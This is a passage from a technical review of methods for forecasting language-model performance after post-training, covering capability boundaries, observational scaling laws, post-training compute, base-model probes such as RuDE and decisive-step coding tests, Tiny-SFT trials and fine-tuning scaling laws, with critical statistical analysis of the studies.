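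The pinball loss does penalise a forecast of 100%. If models score 40% on average, that boundary has a loss of 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's. The sigmoid's loss is 21% lower than the constant baseline's, which is better evidence that compute helps predict the boundary. The flexible curve does equally well by this loss, and separate constants do almost as well, so the data do not strongly favour a sigmoid over other rising shapes.

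Zhang and colleagues tested only within the range of compute that both periods covered. Their results therefore support forecasts for new models in that range, but give little support for extending the curve to a base model trained with more compute than any in the data, where the top of the sigmoid matters most.

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the boundary held from one period to the next. In the *Executive summary* reanalysis, about 0.6% of later models exceeded the earlier boundary on these benchmarks instead of the intended 2%, so it was slightly too high. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval together, about 4.5% exceeded it. Shuffling the dates shrank the difference between the two groups of benchmarks from 3.9 percentage points to 0.9, which suggests that a real change over time caused most of it. But the reanalysis included only three forecast tests, each one quarter ahead.

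In a longer test with Proteus-2k, the boundary fitted to leaderboard models still sat above nearly all the newer models. The main exceptions were on MATH Level 5, where the boundary had risen mostly for models with high pre-training compute, with little sign of improvement for those with low compute.

### Why mathematics moved

Zhang and colleagues also fitted the boundary as a function of parameter count and release date, using both the leaderboard and the newer models. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data.

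A model of that size uses 10²⁴ FLOP if it trains on about 13 trillion tokens. The 53.9% in the earlier table is therefore probably far too low for a model released in 2026, since it comes from leaderboard data that ended in March 2025. The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with the steady boundary there, because this fit uses parameter count instead of compute, and developers can raise compute without changing a model's size by training it on more tokens.

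Better post-training recipes are one explanation for the rise in mathematics, since RL with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics, became common during this period. The form of the tests may also matter, because the two tests whose boundaries moved, IFEval and MATH Level 5, are the only two where models write their own answers. On the other four, models cannot use the long reasoning that RL teaches. This restriction, as well as any real limit on what post-training can do, may explain why their boundaries held steady, so those boundaries may not apply to evaluations that let models reason first.

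Another possibility is that models trained on the test problems (contamination). Zhang and colleagues looked for this with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. They checked whether models released after the competition did better on it than earlier models with similar scores on MATH-500, an older test. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is mild evidence against contamination of AIME 2025. The comparison doesn't test whether models trained on the older MATH problems, which were public before any of these models came out.

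### What the boundary does not estimate

A capability boundary describes the upper edge of performance across a population of models, so it does not estimate what one recipe will do to one base model. Two base models with the same pre-training compute get the same forecast, even if one was trained on far more mathematics. The forecast is also the same whether the developer plans a brief round of SFT or a long RL run.

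Most models score well below the boundary. When the *Executive summary* reanalysis fitted the median instead of the 0.98 quantile, the six estimates at 10²⁴ FLOP fell by 19 points on average, and by 33 on MATH Level 5. Some models score below their own base models. For example, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 4.9 on GPQA and its base model scored 19.7, on a Hugging Face scale where random guessing scores zero.

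The boundary is the 0.98 quantile, so a model drawn at random from the population has only a 2% chance of exceeding it. A developer would need 35 independent attempts for an even chance of exceeding it at least once. Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as a level that a developer can expect to reach "with high probability", which is wrong for a single model. It is a reasonable target for a skilled team that tries many variants and keeps the best, but a poor forecast for a team planning one run.

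The leaderboard models are also an uneven sample of post-training recipes. At least 633 of them derive from Llama 3 8B, while many other bases have only a few derivatives. Some high-ranking entries on the first leaderboard came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging (combining the parameters of several models). Large laboratories' private recipes are mostly absent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if an underrepresented recipe consistently does better, the true limit lies above their curve. An evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities should therefore treat the boundary as a level that people have already reached and that others may exceed.

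### Observational scaling laws

Compute is a crude way to compare base models from different developers, because some developers get much more capability from the same amount. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the models' benchmark scores instead. It covers 77 base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes trained in a similar way. The scores come from eight benchmarks that test general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and other languages.

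Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the information in the eight scores overlaps heavily. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component was close to a general average and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming. Together the three explained about 97%.

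The method then links compute, these components and the score to be forecast. For a model in family f, with S standing for its three component values:

- S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f
- target score ≈ h · σ(β · S + α)

The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families and describe how efficiently each family turns compute into capability. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). The constants in the second formula are the same for all families, so the forecaster can fit them on every available model at once. The forecaster doesn't need to know a model's compute for this step, because the model's components come directly from its benchmark scores.

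To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert β · S + α into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same value. For example, if this value rose by 2 for every tenfold increase in Llama 2's compute, a model whose value is 1 higher than Llama 2 7B's would count as having √10, or about 3.2, times its compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore appear at different points on the horizontal axis.

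Ruan and colleagues tested the method on two techniques that they call post-training, though both are prompting methods that involve no training. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model sees worked examples with their reasoning and writes out its own reasoning before the answer. Self-consistency samples several of these chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared chain-of-thought prompting against a prompt whose examples had no reasoning, and self-consistency with five chains against a single sampled chain.

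They fitted one curve to scores with each technique and another to scores without it. The gap between the curves is the forecast gain. They excluded GSM8K from the benchmarks used to compute the components, since including it would have made the task trivial. They fitted the curves to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 larger ones.

The curves predicted the larger models' scores well and did better than curves based on compute or parameter count. As models became more capable, the benefit of chain of thought grew much more than the benefit of self-consistency. The benchmarks for general knowledge and programming had more weight in the chain-of-thought curve than in the one without it. This suggests that models strong in those areas benefit more from writing out their reasoning, although the weights show only a correlation.

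Applying the method to a training recipe would take much more compute than applying it to a prompt. Testing a prompt at many model sizes requires only evaluation, while testing a recipe requires post-training every model used in the fit. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, but their recommended 12 include models with 70 and 180 billion parameters. A developer could instead use their list of small models, but the forecast would then depend on the trend continuing to larger ones. Errors in the two curves can also add up in the forecast gain.

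Ruan and colleagues did forecast scores for post-trained models in one experiment, on tests of multi-step tasks. They used weaker models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The inputs were benchmark scores from models that were already post-trained, so the result cannot help someone choose between recipes they have not yet trained a model with. The held-out sets were also very small.

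Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to the leaderboard, which consists largely of post-trained models. Three components again explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with pre-training compute. Compute therefore seems useful for forecasting a model's general level, but much less so for forecasting unusual strength in one area.

### When post-training takes a larger share of compute

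Pre-training compute used to be a good approximation to total training compute. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that most language models had about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training compute until around September 2024, when developers found ways to make much larger RL runs worthwhile. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI then concentrated on post-training a smaller model. As a result, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks such as coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone to continue the trend of earlier GPT models.

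A forecaster who knew only the compute of the two models would have ranked them in the wrong order. OpenAI has not published the figures, so this example rests on outside estimates. The comparison also covers only the final training runs, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the old methods would need $20 million and $2 million under the new ones. Epoch AI bases the factor of ten, a kind of compute-equivalent gain, on limited data and notes that it varies between benchmarks.

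On a capability boundary, such a saving moves the curve one unit to the left on the log-compute axis. With the invented sigmoid used earlier, the forecast for a model at the midpoint would rise from 60% to 89%. If the factor differs between benchmarks, each curve moves by a different amount, and an old boundary could remain accurate on a knowledge test but be badly wrong on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this when they fitted Epoch AI's data on leading models, many of them closed. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the harder subset of GPQA, clearly rose with compute, while scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME showed no pattern. The MATH scores may be flat partly because models are nearing the maximum score.

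Adding post-training compute to the total would partly fix this, if developers reported it. But Epoch AI points out that it is hard to decide what to count when a larger model writes training data for a smaller one. Olmo 3 Think's SFT data came mostly from other developers' models, and its own total includes none of the compute behind those models. Performance also depends on how much text a model generates at test time. In an example from MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model with a tenth of the training compute matched a larger one on GPQA Diamond by using 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many.

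Post-training's share of training compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this kind of post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from a hundredth of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months, and any further increase would require a much larger total budget. For this reason, in September 2025 Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Even if total compute resumes its earlier growth, boundaries fitted to models from before the change will remain out of date.

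A forecaster can refit the boundary on recent models without testing all of them. Zhang and colleagues choose the models that most reduce the uncertainty of the fitted curve relative to their parameter count, while spreading the choices across the range of compute. Using about 20% of the full evaluation budget, also measured by parameter count, gave nearly the same boundaries as testing every model. On GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough, but in the *Executive summary* reanalysis, cutting the budget from 20% to 5% roughly doubled the error across all six tests.

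## Forecasting from tests run on the base model

A capability boundary gives the same forecast for every base model with the same pre-training compute, so it cannot help a laboratory choose between such checkpoints. To choose, the laboratory has to test the checkpoints themselves. These tests take little compute compared with post-training, but they are useful only if they rank the checkpoints in roughly the same order as their performance after post-training.

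### Why ordinary benchmarks mislead

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* finds only weak correlations between base models' accuracy on knowledge tests such as MMLU and the HealthBench scores of their instruction-tuned versions. Developers already run such tests on their base models, which makes the scores a convenient starting point for forecasts. But MMLU tests whether a model can pick the right option, whereas HealthBench tests whether it can write good medical advice, which a grader checks against a rubric, or list of criteria.

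Coding benchmarks have a similar problem when the post-trained model will work as an agent. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a reported bug in a real software project by reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps, and the project's tests determine whether it succeeded. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by NVIDIA researchers, compared ten public base models' scores on shorter coding tests with the pass@1 of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified.

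| Test of the base model | What the model does | Spearman correlation with SWE-bench Verified after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writes short functions | −0.394 |
| MBPP | Writes short functions | 0.091 |
| CRUXEval-I | Works out a program's input | 0.394 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves competition problems | 0.455 |
| CRUXEval-O | Works out a program's output | 0.758 |
| RepoBench XFirst | Completes code using other files in the project | 0.830 |

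Easy tests predict poorly partly because strong base models get similar scores on them. The ten models' MBPP scores range only from 67 to 86, while their later SWE-bench Verified scores range from 39 to 81. With ten models, HumanEval's correlation of −0.394 has a 95% interval of about −0.82 to 0.31, which includes zero, so the negative value doesn't mean that a forecaster should prefer models that do badly on HumanEval.

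Running SWE-bench Verified on the base models doesn't predict their post-trained performance either. Yu and colleagues tested six, and five solved no tasks. The sixth, Qwen 3.5 35B, solved 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six. The team suspects that Qwen's base model was more familiar with text laid out as an agent's commands and results.

### Perplexity among models of equal size

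Perplexity, another readily available measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Perplexity falls as models grow, and larger models usually do better after fine-tuning. But a laboratory choosing between checkpoints of the same size needs to know whether perplexity predicts which of them will do better after fine-tuning.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, using 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model. They trained each variant on 100 billion tokens, changing the training objective, the mix of sources, the length of the documents or the labels attached to them. They then fine-tuned every variant separately on three kinds of task. The 50 variants form 1,225 pairs, and the table shows how often each indicator picked the variant in each pair that did better after fine-tuning,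 which random guessing would do half the time.

| Indicator | Common sense | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling gaps in a text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on the retrieval questions with five worked examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier trained on five indicators | 75% | 73% | 75% |

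The classifier's figures come from variants left out of its training, where the worked-example score managed 69%, 72% and 68%.

Perplexity did much worse than guessing. Choosing the variant with the higher perplexity would have been right about two thirds of the time. This is probably because the variants had different training objectives. Many learned to fill gaps in a text, either instead of or as well as predicting the next token. Perplexity at next-token prediction favours variants trained on that task, but gap-filling can be better preparation for fine-tuning. This reason to expect a reversal doesn't apply if a laboratory trains all its candidates on next-token prediction, so the study is stronger evidence that perplexity can fail than that it usually does.

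Even the better indicators were unreliable on close pairs. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs by how much the two variants differed after fine-tuning. The classifier was right about 90% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, and close to 50% in the fifth with the smallest. When they used its choices to rank the variants, the best one was always in the top seven or eight. If each ranking covered the 20 variants that the study's split leaves for testing, a developer could skip at least 60% of the fine-tuning runs without losing the best model, but would still have to fine-tune the remaining variants to choose between them.

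### Recognising a better response

A base model may be able to tell a good response from a worse one before it can reliably write either. RuDE (Rubric-based Discriminative Evaluation), the method that *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* proposes, scores base models on this ability. For a prompt x with a good response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the score is

S = average over pairs of 1[log p(y⁺|x) > log p(y⁻|x)]

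where p is the probability that the base model gives a response, and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.8 means that the model gave the good response more probability in 80% of pairs.

The paper argues that a base model which already favours good responses needs to change less in post-training, and cites DPO in support. DPO's formula does little to support this argument, because its loss starts at log 2 for every base model, whichever response that model favours. The case for RuDE therefore depends on its results.

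Two other models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1, build the pairs. Gemini writes a response, GPT-4.1 checks it against every criterion in the rubric, and Gemini revises it until it meets them all. Gemini then writes a worse response of about the same length that breaks a chosen number of criteria, and GPT-4.1 checks that it breaks those criteria and still meets all the others. In one pair, a hospital pharmacist asks about antibiotics for an 85-year-old patient with poor kidney function. Both responses recommend the same safer treatment and give the same backup dose, but only the better one mentions local patterns of antibiotic resistance. The set has 28,683 pairs covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. The researchers checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the labels on 92 of them.

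Simpler ways of making pairs failed. When a model rewrote one passage of a good response to break a criterion, base models with 30 and 235 billion parameters scored 79.2% and 80.6%, too close to tell the models apart. The paper attributes this to noticeable breaks between the rewritten passage and the text around it. Pairing the best and worst of 32 ordinary responses from one model also failed. GPT-5 picked the better of its own responses only 27.1% of the time, and the 30-billion-parameter base model scored as low as 7.0%. The paper concludes that these pairs were too hard, but difficulty alone would push scores towards 50%. To score far below that, the models must either have consistently favoured the lower-scoring response or often failed to give a usable answer.

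The same doubt applies, more mildly, to the main results. The researchers put two responses in one prompt, labelled A and B, after two worked examples, and had the model choose between them, whereas the formula implies comparing the probabilities of two separate responses. Qwen2.5-7B scored below 50% in all four areas, so a low RuDE score may partly reflect trouble with long prompts or with the two-option format.

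The base models' RuDE scores still had Pearson correlations above 0.9 with their instruction-tuned versions' scores on the corresponding benchmarks, including 0.91 on AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions. These correlations come from the easier pairs, in which the worse response breaks three or five criteria. When the worse response breaks only one, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model on AdvancedIF, falls from 93.1% to 70.1%.

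In the small RL check mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B finished in the same order as their RuDE scores on medical pairs, which were 63.6%, 53.9% and 40.7%. The gaps between these scores are 9.7 and 13.2 points. A laboratory comparing neighbouring checkpoints from one training run would usually see much smaller gaps, and the check did not test whether RuDE can rank models that close together. According to the paper, a model may recognise a good response and still be unable to write one.

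### Probing the decisive step of a coding task

Yu and colleagues get around base models' inability to work as agents by letting a stronger model do most of the work. They collected successful runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on coding tasks, then looked for the moment at which each run solved its task. Let C be the steps that change code, P_T all the changes made up to and including step T, and V the task's tests, with V = 1 if they pass. The decisive step is

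T* = the smallest T in C for which V(P_T) = 1

Checking every step would be slow, because each check requires rebuilding the project and running its tests. The team used bisection, which tests a step near the middle and then repeats the search in the half where the tests go from failing to passing. A run with 16 code changes needs about five checks instead of 16. This assumes that once the tests pass, later changes don't break them again.

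Yu and colleagues prompt the base model with everything before the decisive step, where the stronger model's action is known to solve the task. They then test the base model at that step with three tests, which they call probes.

Decisive-Action BPB measures how much probability the base model gives to the successful action, in bits per byte:

BPB = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it)

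The sum covers the action's tokens, and B is the action's length in bytes, excluding the brackets and labels that only mark it as a command. Lower scores are better. On one set of tasks, Nemotron 3 Nano averaged 0.149 bits per byte and Qwen 3.5 35B averaged 0.092. At these rates, a 200-byte action takes 29.8 and 18.4 bits, so Qwen would give the action about 2^11.4, or 2,700, times as much probability. Measuring only the decisive step instead of every step raised the Spearman correlation with SWE-bench Verified from 0.915 to 0.964 because it corrected the order of two pairs of models.

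BPB is weak on code because a single wrong character can make a working action fail while barely changing its probability. Patch MCQ therefore shows the base model the successful action and three alternatives that fail the task's tests, and the model picks a letter. Each question appears four times with the options rotated, and the score uses each option's average probability to cancel any preference for a particular letter. In the version with the highest correlations, the model first writes up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning. On one set of tasks, the models' accuracy ranged from 29% to 51%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scoring each option separately by BPB lowered the correlation from 0.867 to 0.665. This suggests that RuDE's side-by-side prompt may be better than its formula.

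The remaining probe, prefix-conditioned pass@K, requires the base model to write code. The model takes over just before the decisive step and has up to three steps to finish the task. It succeeds if any of K attempts passes the tests. This resembles using base pass@k to predict RL results, except that the base model starts most of the way through. Because the model still needs help formatting commands, the team ended each prompt with an instruction to edit the code and the opening characters of a command. In a small trial, adding those characters raised the share of usable commands from 27% to 50%. The scores therefore depend on the surrounding software as well as the model. They also depend on the servers, since one model scored zero on an overloaded server and 0.347 on a clean rerun.

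The table gives the Spearman correlations for the ten models. DeepSWE is a separate benchmark of original programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work.

| Source of the runs → benchmark after post-training | Decisive-Action BPB | Patch MCQ | Prefix-conditioned pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE → SWE-bench Verified | 0.964 | 0.867 | 0.951 |
| SWE-bench Verified → SWE-bench Verified | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.906 |
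| DeepSWE → SWE-bench Multilingual | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.945 |
| DeepSWE → Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.833 | 0.796 | 0.930 |

More attempts don't always help. On runs from SWE-bench Verified, the pass@K correlation fell from 0.988 with 16 attempts to 0.906 with 32, because with 32 the stronger models solved most of the tasks and two of them tied. The correlation also depends on the choice of tasks, and Patch MCQ's fell to 0.61 on runs from SWE-Pro, a set of longer tasks.

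### What ten models can show

Yu and colleagues give no intervals for these correlations and describe them as indicative. The Fisher transformation provides a rough interval. It converts a correlation r into a value z whose sampling error is close to normal, with a standard error that depends only on the number of models n:

- z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))
- standard error = 1 / √(n − 3)

For Patch MCQ's correlation of 0.903, z = ½ · ln(1.903/0.097) = 1.488. With ten models, the standard error of z is 1/√(10 − 3) = 0.378, so its 95% interval is 1.488 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or 0.747 to 2.229. Converting back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) gives a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.98 for the correlation.

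The formula was designed for Pearson correlations. A standard adjustment for Spearman correlations multiplies the standard error by √(1 + r²/2), which widens the interval to 0.54 to 0.98. A forecaster could rely on the probe almost completely if the true correlation were near 0.98, but if it were near 0.54, the probe would often rank two similar models in the wrong order.

Without the adjustment, the interval is 0.85 to 0.99 for Decisive-Action BPB's correlation of 0.964 and 0.42 to 0.96 for RepoBench's 0.830. The overlap doesn't prove that the two tests are equally good, because both were run on the same ten models and their errors may be correlated. A better comparison would resample the ten models many times, recompute both correlations each time and look at the difference between them.

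These intervals also don't account for how the figures were chosen. Yu and colleagues compared different steps, scoring methods and numbers of attempts on the same ten models whose order they wanted to predict. The introduction's figures for the three probes (0.964, 0.903 and 0.988) come from two different sets of runs, and each figure is from the set on which that probe did best or nearly best. A new group of models would probably give somewhat lower correlations.

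### Size, age and general ability

Larger and newer base models tend to do better at most things, so a test can rank them accurately just by reflecting their size or age. Neither the RuDE paper nor Yu and colleagues compare their tests with a forecast based on parameter count or release date.

The RuDE results suggest that size explains much of the variation in scores. Across the twelve of sixteen models whose names include their size, the average RuDE score has a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with parameter count. Size doesn't explain the RL check, where the smaller Qwen3-4B beat Qwen2.5-7B, as RuDE predicted. But Qwen3 is the newer generation, so release date would have predicted the same result.

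Among the ten coding models, the larger model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified after post-training in every comparison within the Nemotron and DeepSeek V4 families. Size doesn't explain all of the differences, since Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, scored only 2.1 points higher than Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion. Age also plays a part. The three models whose technical reports date from 2025 average 55.9%, and the seven from 2026 average 70.0%.

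APTBench, an older set of tests for base models that Yu and colleagues examined for comparison, provides more worrying evidence. They judged 727 of its 1,682 software engineering questions invalid, including one in which two options were identical and only one counted as right. Yet the average score on APTBench's software engineering tests correlated at 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified, slightly higher than the 0.867 correlation between Patch MCQ and DeepSWE runs. One of APTBench's research tests in Chinese, scored by word overlap with a reference answer, reached 0.988. That was the highest of 21 APTBench figures, so luck probably raised it. But a test of research in Chinese can hardly measure skill at repairing software, so its correlation must come mostly from general ability. General ability may also explain much of the coding probes' correlations.

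A partial correlation would help settle this. It estimates how strongly a probe p goes with the final score y after removing what both share with size s:

(r_py − r_ps · r_sy) / √((1 − r_ps²)(1 − r_sy²))

Suppose the probe correlates at 0.90 with the final score and 0.85 with size, and size correlates at 0.80 with the final score. The partial correlation between the probe and the final score, controlling for size, is then 0.22/0.316, or 0.70. With ten models, its 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.93, using n − 4 instead of n − 3 in the standard error because size is controlled for. Ten models would therefore barely be enough to show that the probe predicts anything beyond what size does. Comparing models of equal size, as Zeng and colleagues did, removes the need to control for size, but nobody has yet published such a comparison for the coding probes.

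General ability is still worth measuring when the candidate models come from different developers. A lab choosing between checkpoints of the same size and age needs a test that detects smaller differences, and the published correlations don't show that RuDE or the coding probes can.

### Small trial fine-tunes

A laboratory can also give each checkpoint a small amount of post-training and test the result. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes using this method, called Tiny-SFT, during the pre-training of their model 801-30B-A3B. The model has 30 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them for each token, and trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The Tiny-SFT data has 6.33 billion tokens, split almost evenly between mathematics, science and code, with a small share of instruction following.

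The team trained 23 checkpoints on the same data, with two passes for the first 13 and one for the last 10. Together, these runs used about 2% as many tokens as pre-training and showed progress that the base checkpoints' scores did not.

| Pre-training tokens | Base score, first → last checkpoint | Score after Tiny-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion | 60.96 → 60.76 | 65.34 → 66.83 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion | 64.59 → 65.21 | 70.54 → 72.93 |

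In the first interval, a developer looking only at base scores might have stopped training or changed the data. The two columns of scores come from different benchmarks (22 for the base model and 13 after fine-tuning), so only the trends are comparable. The fine-tuned scores may have risen partly because those 13 benchmarks cover skills that were still improving, rather than because fine-tuning revealed hidden abilities. Running the 13 benchmarks on the base checkpoints too, in a form base models can handle, would help distinguish these explanations.

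The base scores also ranked the checkpoints differently from the Tiny-SFT scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.796 for the earlier group and only 0.438 for the later one. But the report's figures show that simply ranking the checkpoints from earliest to latest would have predicted the Tiny-SFT order much better, with a correlation of 0.96 in both groups. Within a single healthy run, Tiny-SFT therefore mostly confirms that more pre-training still helps. This is useful to know when base scores have stopped rising, but it doesn't show that Tiny-SFT works for comparing checkpoints trained in different ways.

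The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The results also don't show whether the checkpoints would keep their Tiny-SFT ranking after RL, because the team planned full post-training for a later release.

One short trial can also favour the wrong model if another learns faster. To compare different base models, the 801 team fits a line to each model's scores during fine-tuning on one subject:

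s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀)

Suppose one model scores 50 at the first measurement and gains 4 points for each tenfold increase in fine-tuning, while another scores 44 and gains 10. The two are level after ten times as much fine-tuning, and the second is ahead from then on. Measuring the scores at several points in a fine-tuning trial takes little more work than measuring only the last one, and it shows whether one model is likely to overtake the other before the planned amount of training.

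### From a ranking to a score

The ten post-trained coding models came from different laboratories with different recipes, so Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the base models themselves. They gave each model the same SFT on 16.8 billion tokens and tested all three with the same software and settings.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified after identical SFT | Public post-trained version | Difference |
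|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5 | 38.8 | 10.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1 | 60.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 61.2 | 69.2 | 8.0 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the scores differ by 7 to 10 points. The public versions had their developers' full post-training, and some of their scores come from other testing software, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from each. With SWE-Pro runs, all three probes also put the models in this order. With DeepSWE runs, Decisive-Action BPB and Patch MCQ each swapped two of them. Three models are only weak evidence in any case.

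A forecaster who needs a score has to convert the probe's result using models that have already been post-trained. A straight line fitted to the ten public models, with Decisive-Action BPB as the predictor, would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. For a new model near the middle of the range, the 95% prediction interval would be roughly 9 points either way. This interval holds only if the recipe and testing setup are similar to those behind the public scores. Under Yu and colleagues' SFT recipe, all three models would have fallen well below their public scores, and no test of the base models could have revealed this. A laboratory with its own recipe therefore needs to post-train a few reference models with it and fit the line to those. An evaluator deciding whether a model will stay below a danger threshold can't rely on a ranking alone, because a change of recipe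 can raise every model's score by several points without changing their order.

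## Forecasting supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning

Tests of a base model don't account for the post-training recipe, so they can't show what a developer would gain by doubling the number of fine-tuning examples. Supervised fine-tuning is the easiest post-training stage to describe with a formula, because its main input is a countable set of examples and it minimises the same next-token loss that scaling laws already describe for pre-training.

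### A joint law for model size and data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted such a formula. They are a different team from the one that fitted the capability boundary. Their law is

L = A / (X^α · D^β) + E

L is the loss on test examples from the fine-tuning task, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. X is either the number of model parameters or the number of pre-training tokens, and the team fitted the law separately for each. E is the loss that remains however large X and D become, and the rest is the reducible loss. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as X and D grow, and A sets its overall size.

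The team pre-trained their own models, with 1 to 16 billion parameters, on either English and German or English and Chinese text. They then fine-tuned the models to translate from English into the other language, or to summarise articles in four languages. They fitted the law to the smaller models and datasets and tested it on the largest ones.

For German translation, with training that updates every parameter, the fitted constants are A = 1.2 × 10⁵, α = 0.52 for model size, β = 0.15 for data size and E = 0.75 for the irreducible loss. A model with a billion parameters trained on a million examples has a reducible loss of about 0.32 and a total loss of 1.07. Doubling the examples multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.15), or 0.90, which brings the total to 1.03. Doubling the parameters instead multiplies it by 0.70 and brings the total to 0.97. To match the larger model through data alone,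 a developer would need 2^(0.52/0.15), or about 11 times as many examples.

The table shows the same calculation for all three tasks. LoRA uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

| Reduction in reducible loss from doubling | German translation | Chinese translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30% | 21% | 15% |
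| Pre-training tokens | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning examples, all parameters trained | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning examples, LoRA | 5% | 2% | 2% |

The LoRA row comes from datasets of at most 100,000 examples, while the other fine-tuning row covers up to 25 million. Doubling the number of parameters that LoRA adds changed the reducible loss by less than half a percent. The exponents vary so much between tasks that a forecaster can't reuse published values for a new task. But fitting β for a new task requires only a small model and datasets of several sizes.

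Because the terms multiply, doubling the data removes the same share of the reducible loss at every model size. A larger model has less reducible loss, so the absolute improvement falls from about 0.03 at one billion parameters to 0.007 at 16 billion. An additive law, with separate terms for X and D, would give both models the same absolute improvement. The evidence for the multiplicative law is modest. On German translation, its average error on held-out results was 0.0048 when model size varied, compared with 0.0079 for the additive law, but the additive law did slightly better on summarisation.

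The largest prediction errors were for the 16-billion-parameter model on Chinese translation, especially with LoRA and another parameter-efficient method. The fit used only four smaller model sizes. Pre-training of the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model had also been unstable, and its pre-training loss was already higher than the trend across the smaller models. A forecaster can check for this problem before fine-tuning by seeing whether the large model's pre-training loss lies on the curve fitted to the smaller models' losses.

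### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher score

The law forecasts loss, but most decisions depend on a benchmark score. Loss averages over every token in a response, while the score may depend on only one. Suppose one token in a 200-token response determines whether the answer is right. Training raises the probability of each of the other 199 tokens from 0.80 to 0.85 but lowers that of the deciding token from 0.6 to 0.4. The loss falls by about a quarter, from 0.22 to 0.17, even though the model has become less likely to give the right answer.

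Developers also compute the loss by giving the model the correct earlier tokens at every step. When it generates text, the model continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared perplexity with measures of the quality of the models' text. Lower perplexity usually went with better text, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.995 in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the setting of the worked example above, German translation with every parameter trained and model size varying, where the correlation was −0.18. A forecaster could predict the loss there quite accurately and still learn little about translation quality.

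The loss also measures performance only on the task in the fine-tuning data, so it can fall while the model gets worse at other tasks. In most cases, training every parameter made the models worse at learning from examples in a prompt, and more fine-tuning data often made them worse still.

### A reversal between 8 and 68 billion parameters

Developers use instruction tuning partly to improve performance on tasks outside the training data, and the joint law doesn't cover those tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) studied this with a model called FLAN. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and sorted them into twelve groups, such as translation and reading comprehension. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the training data included nothing from its group.

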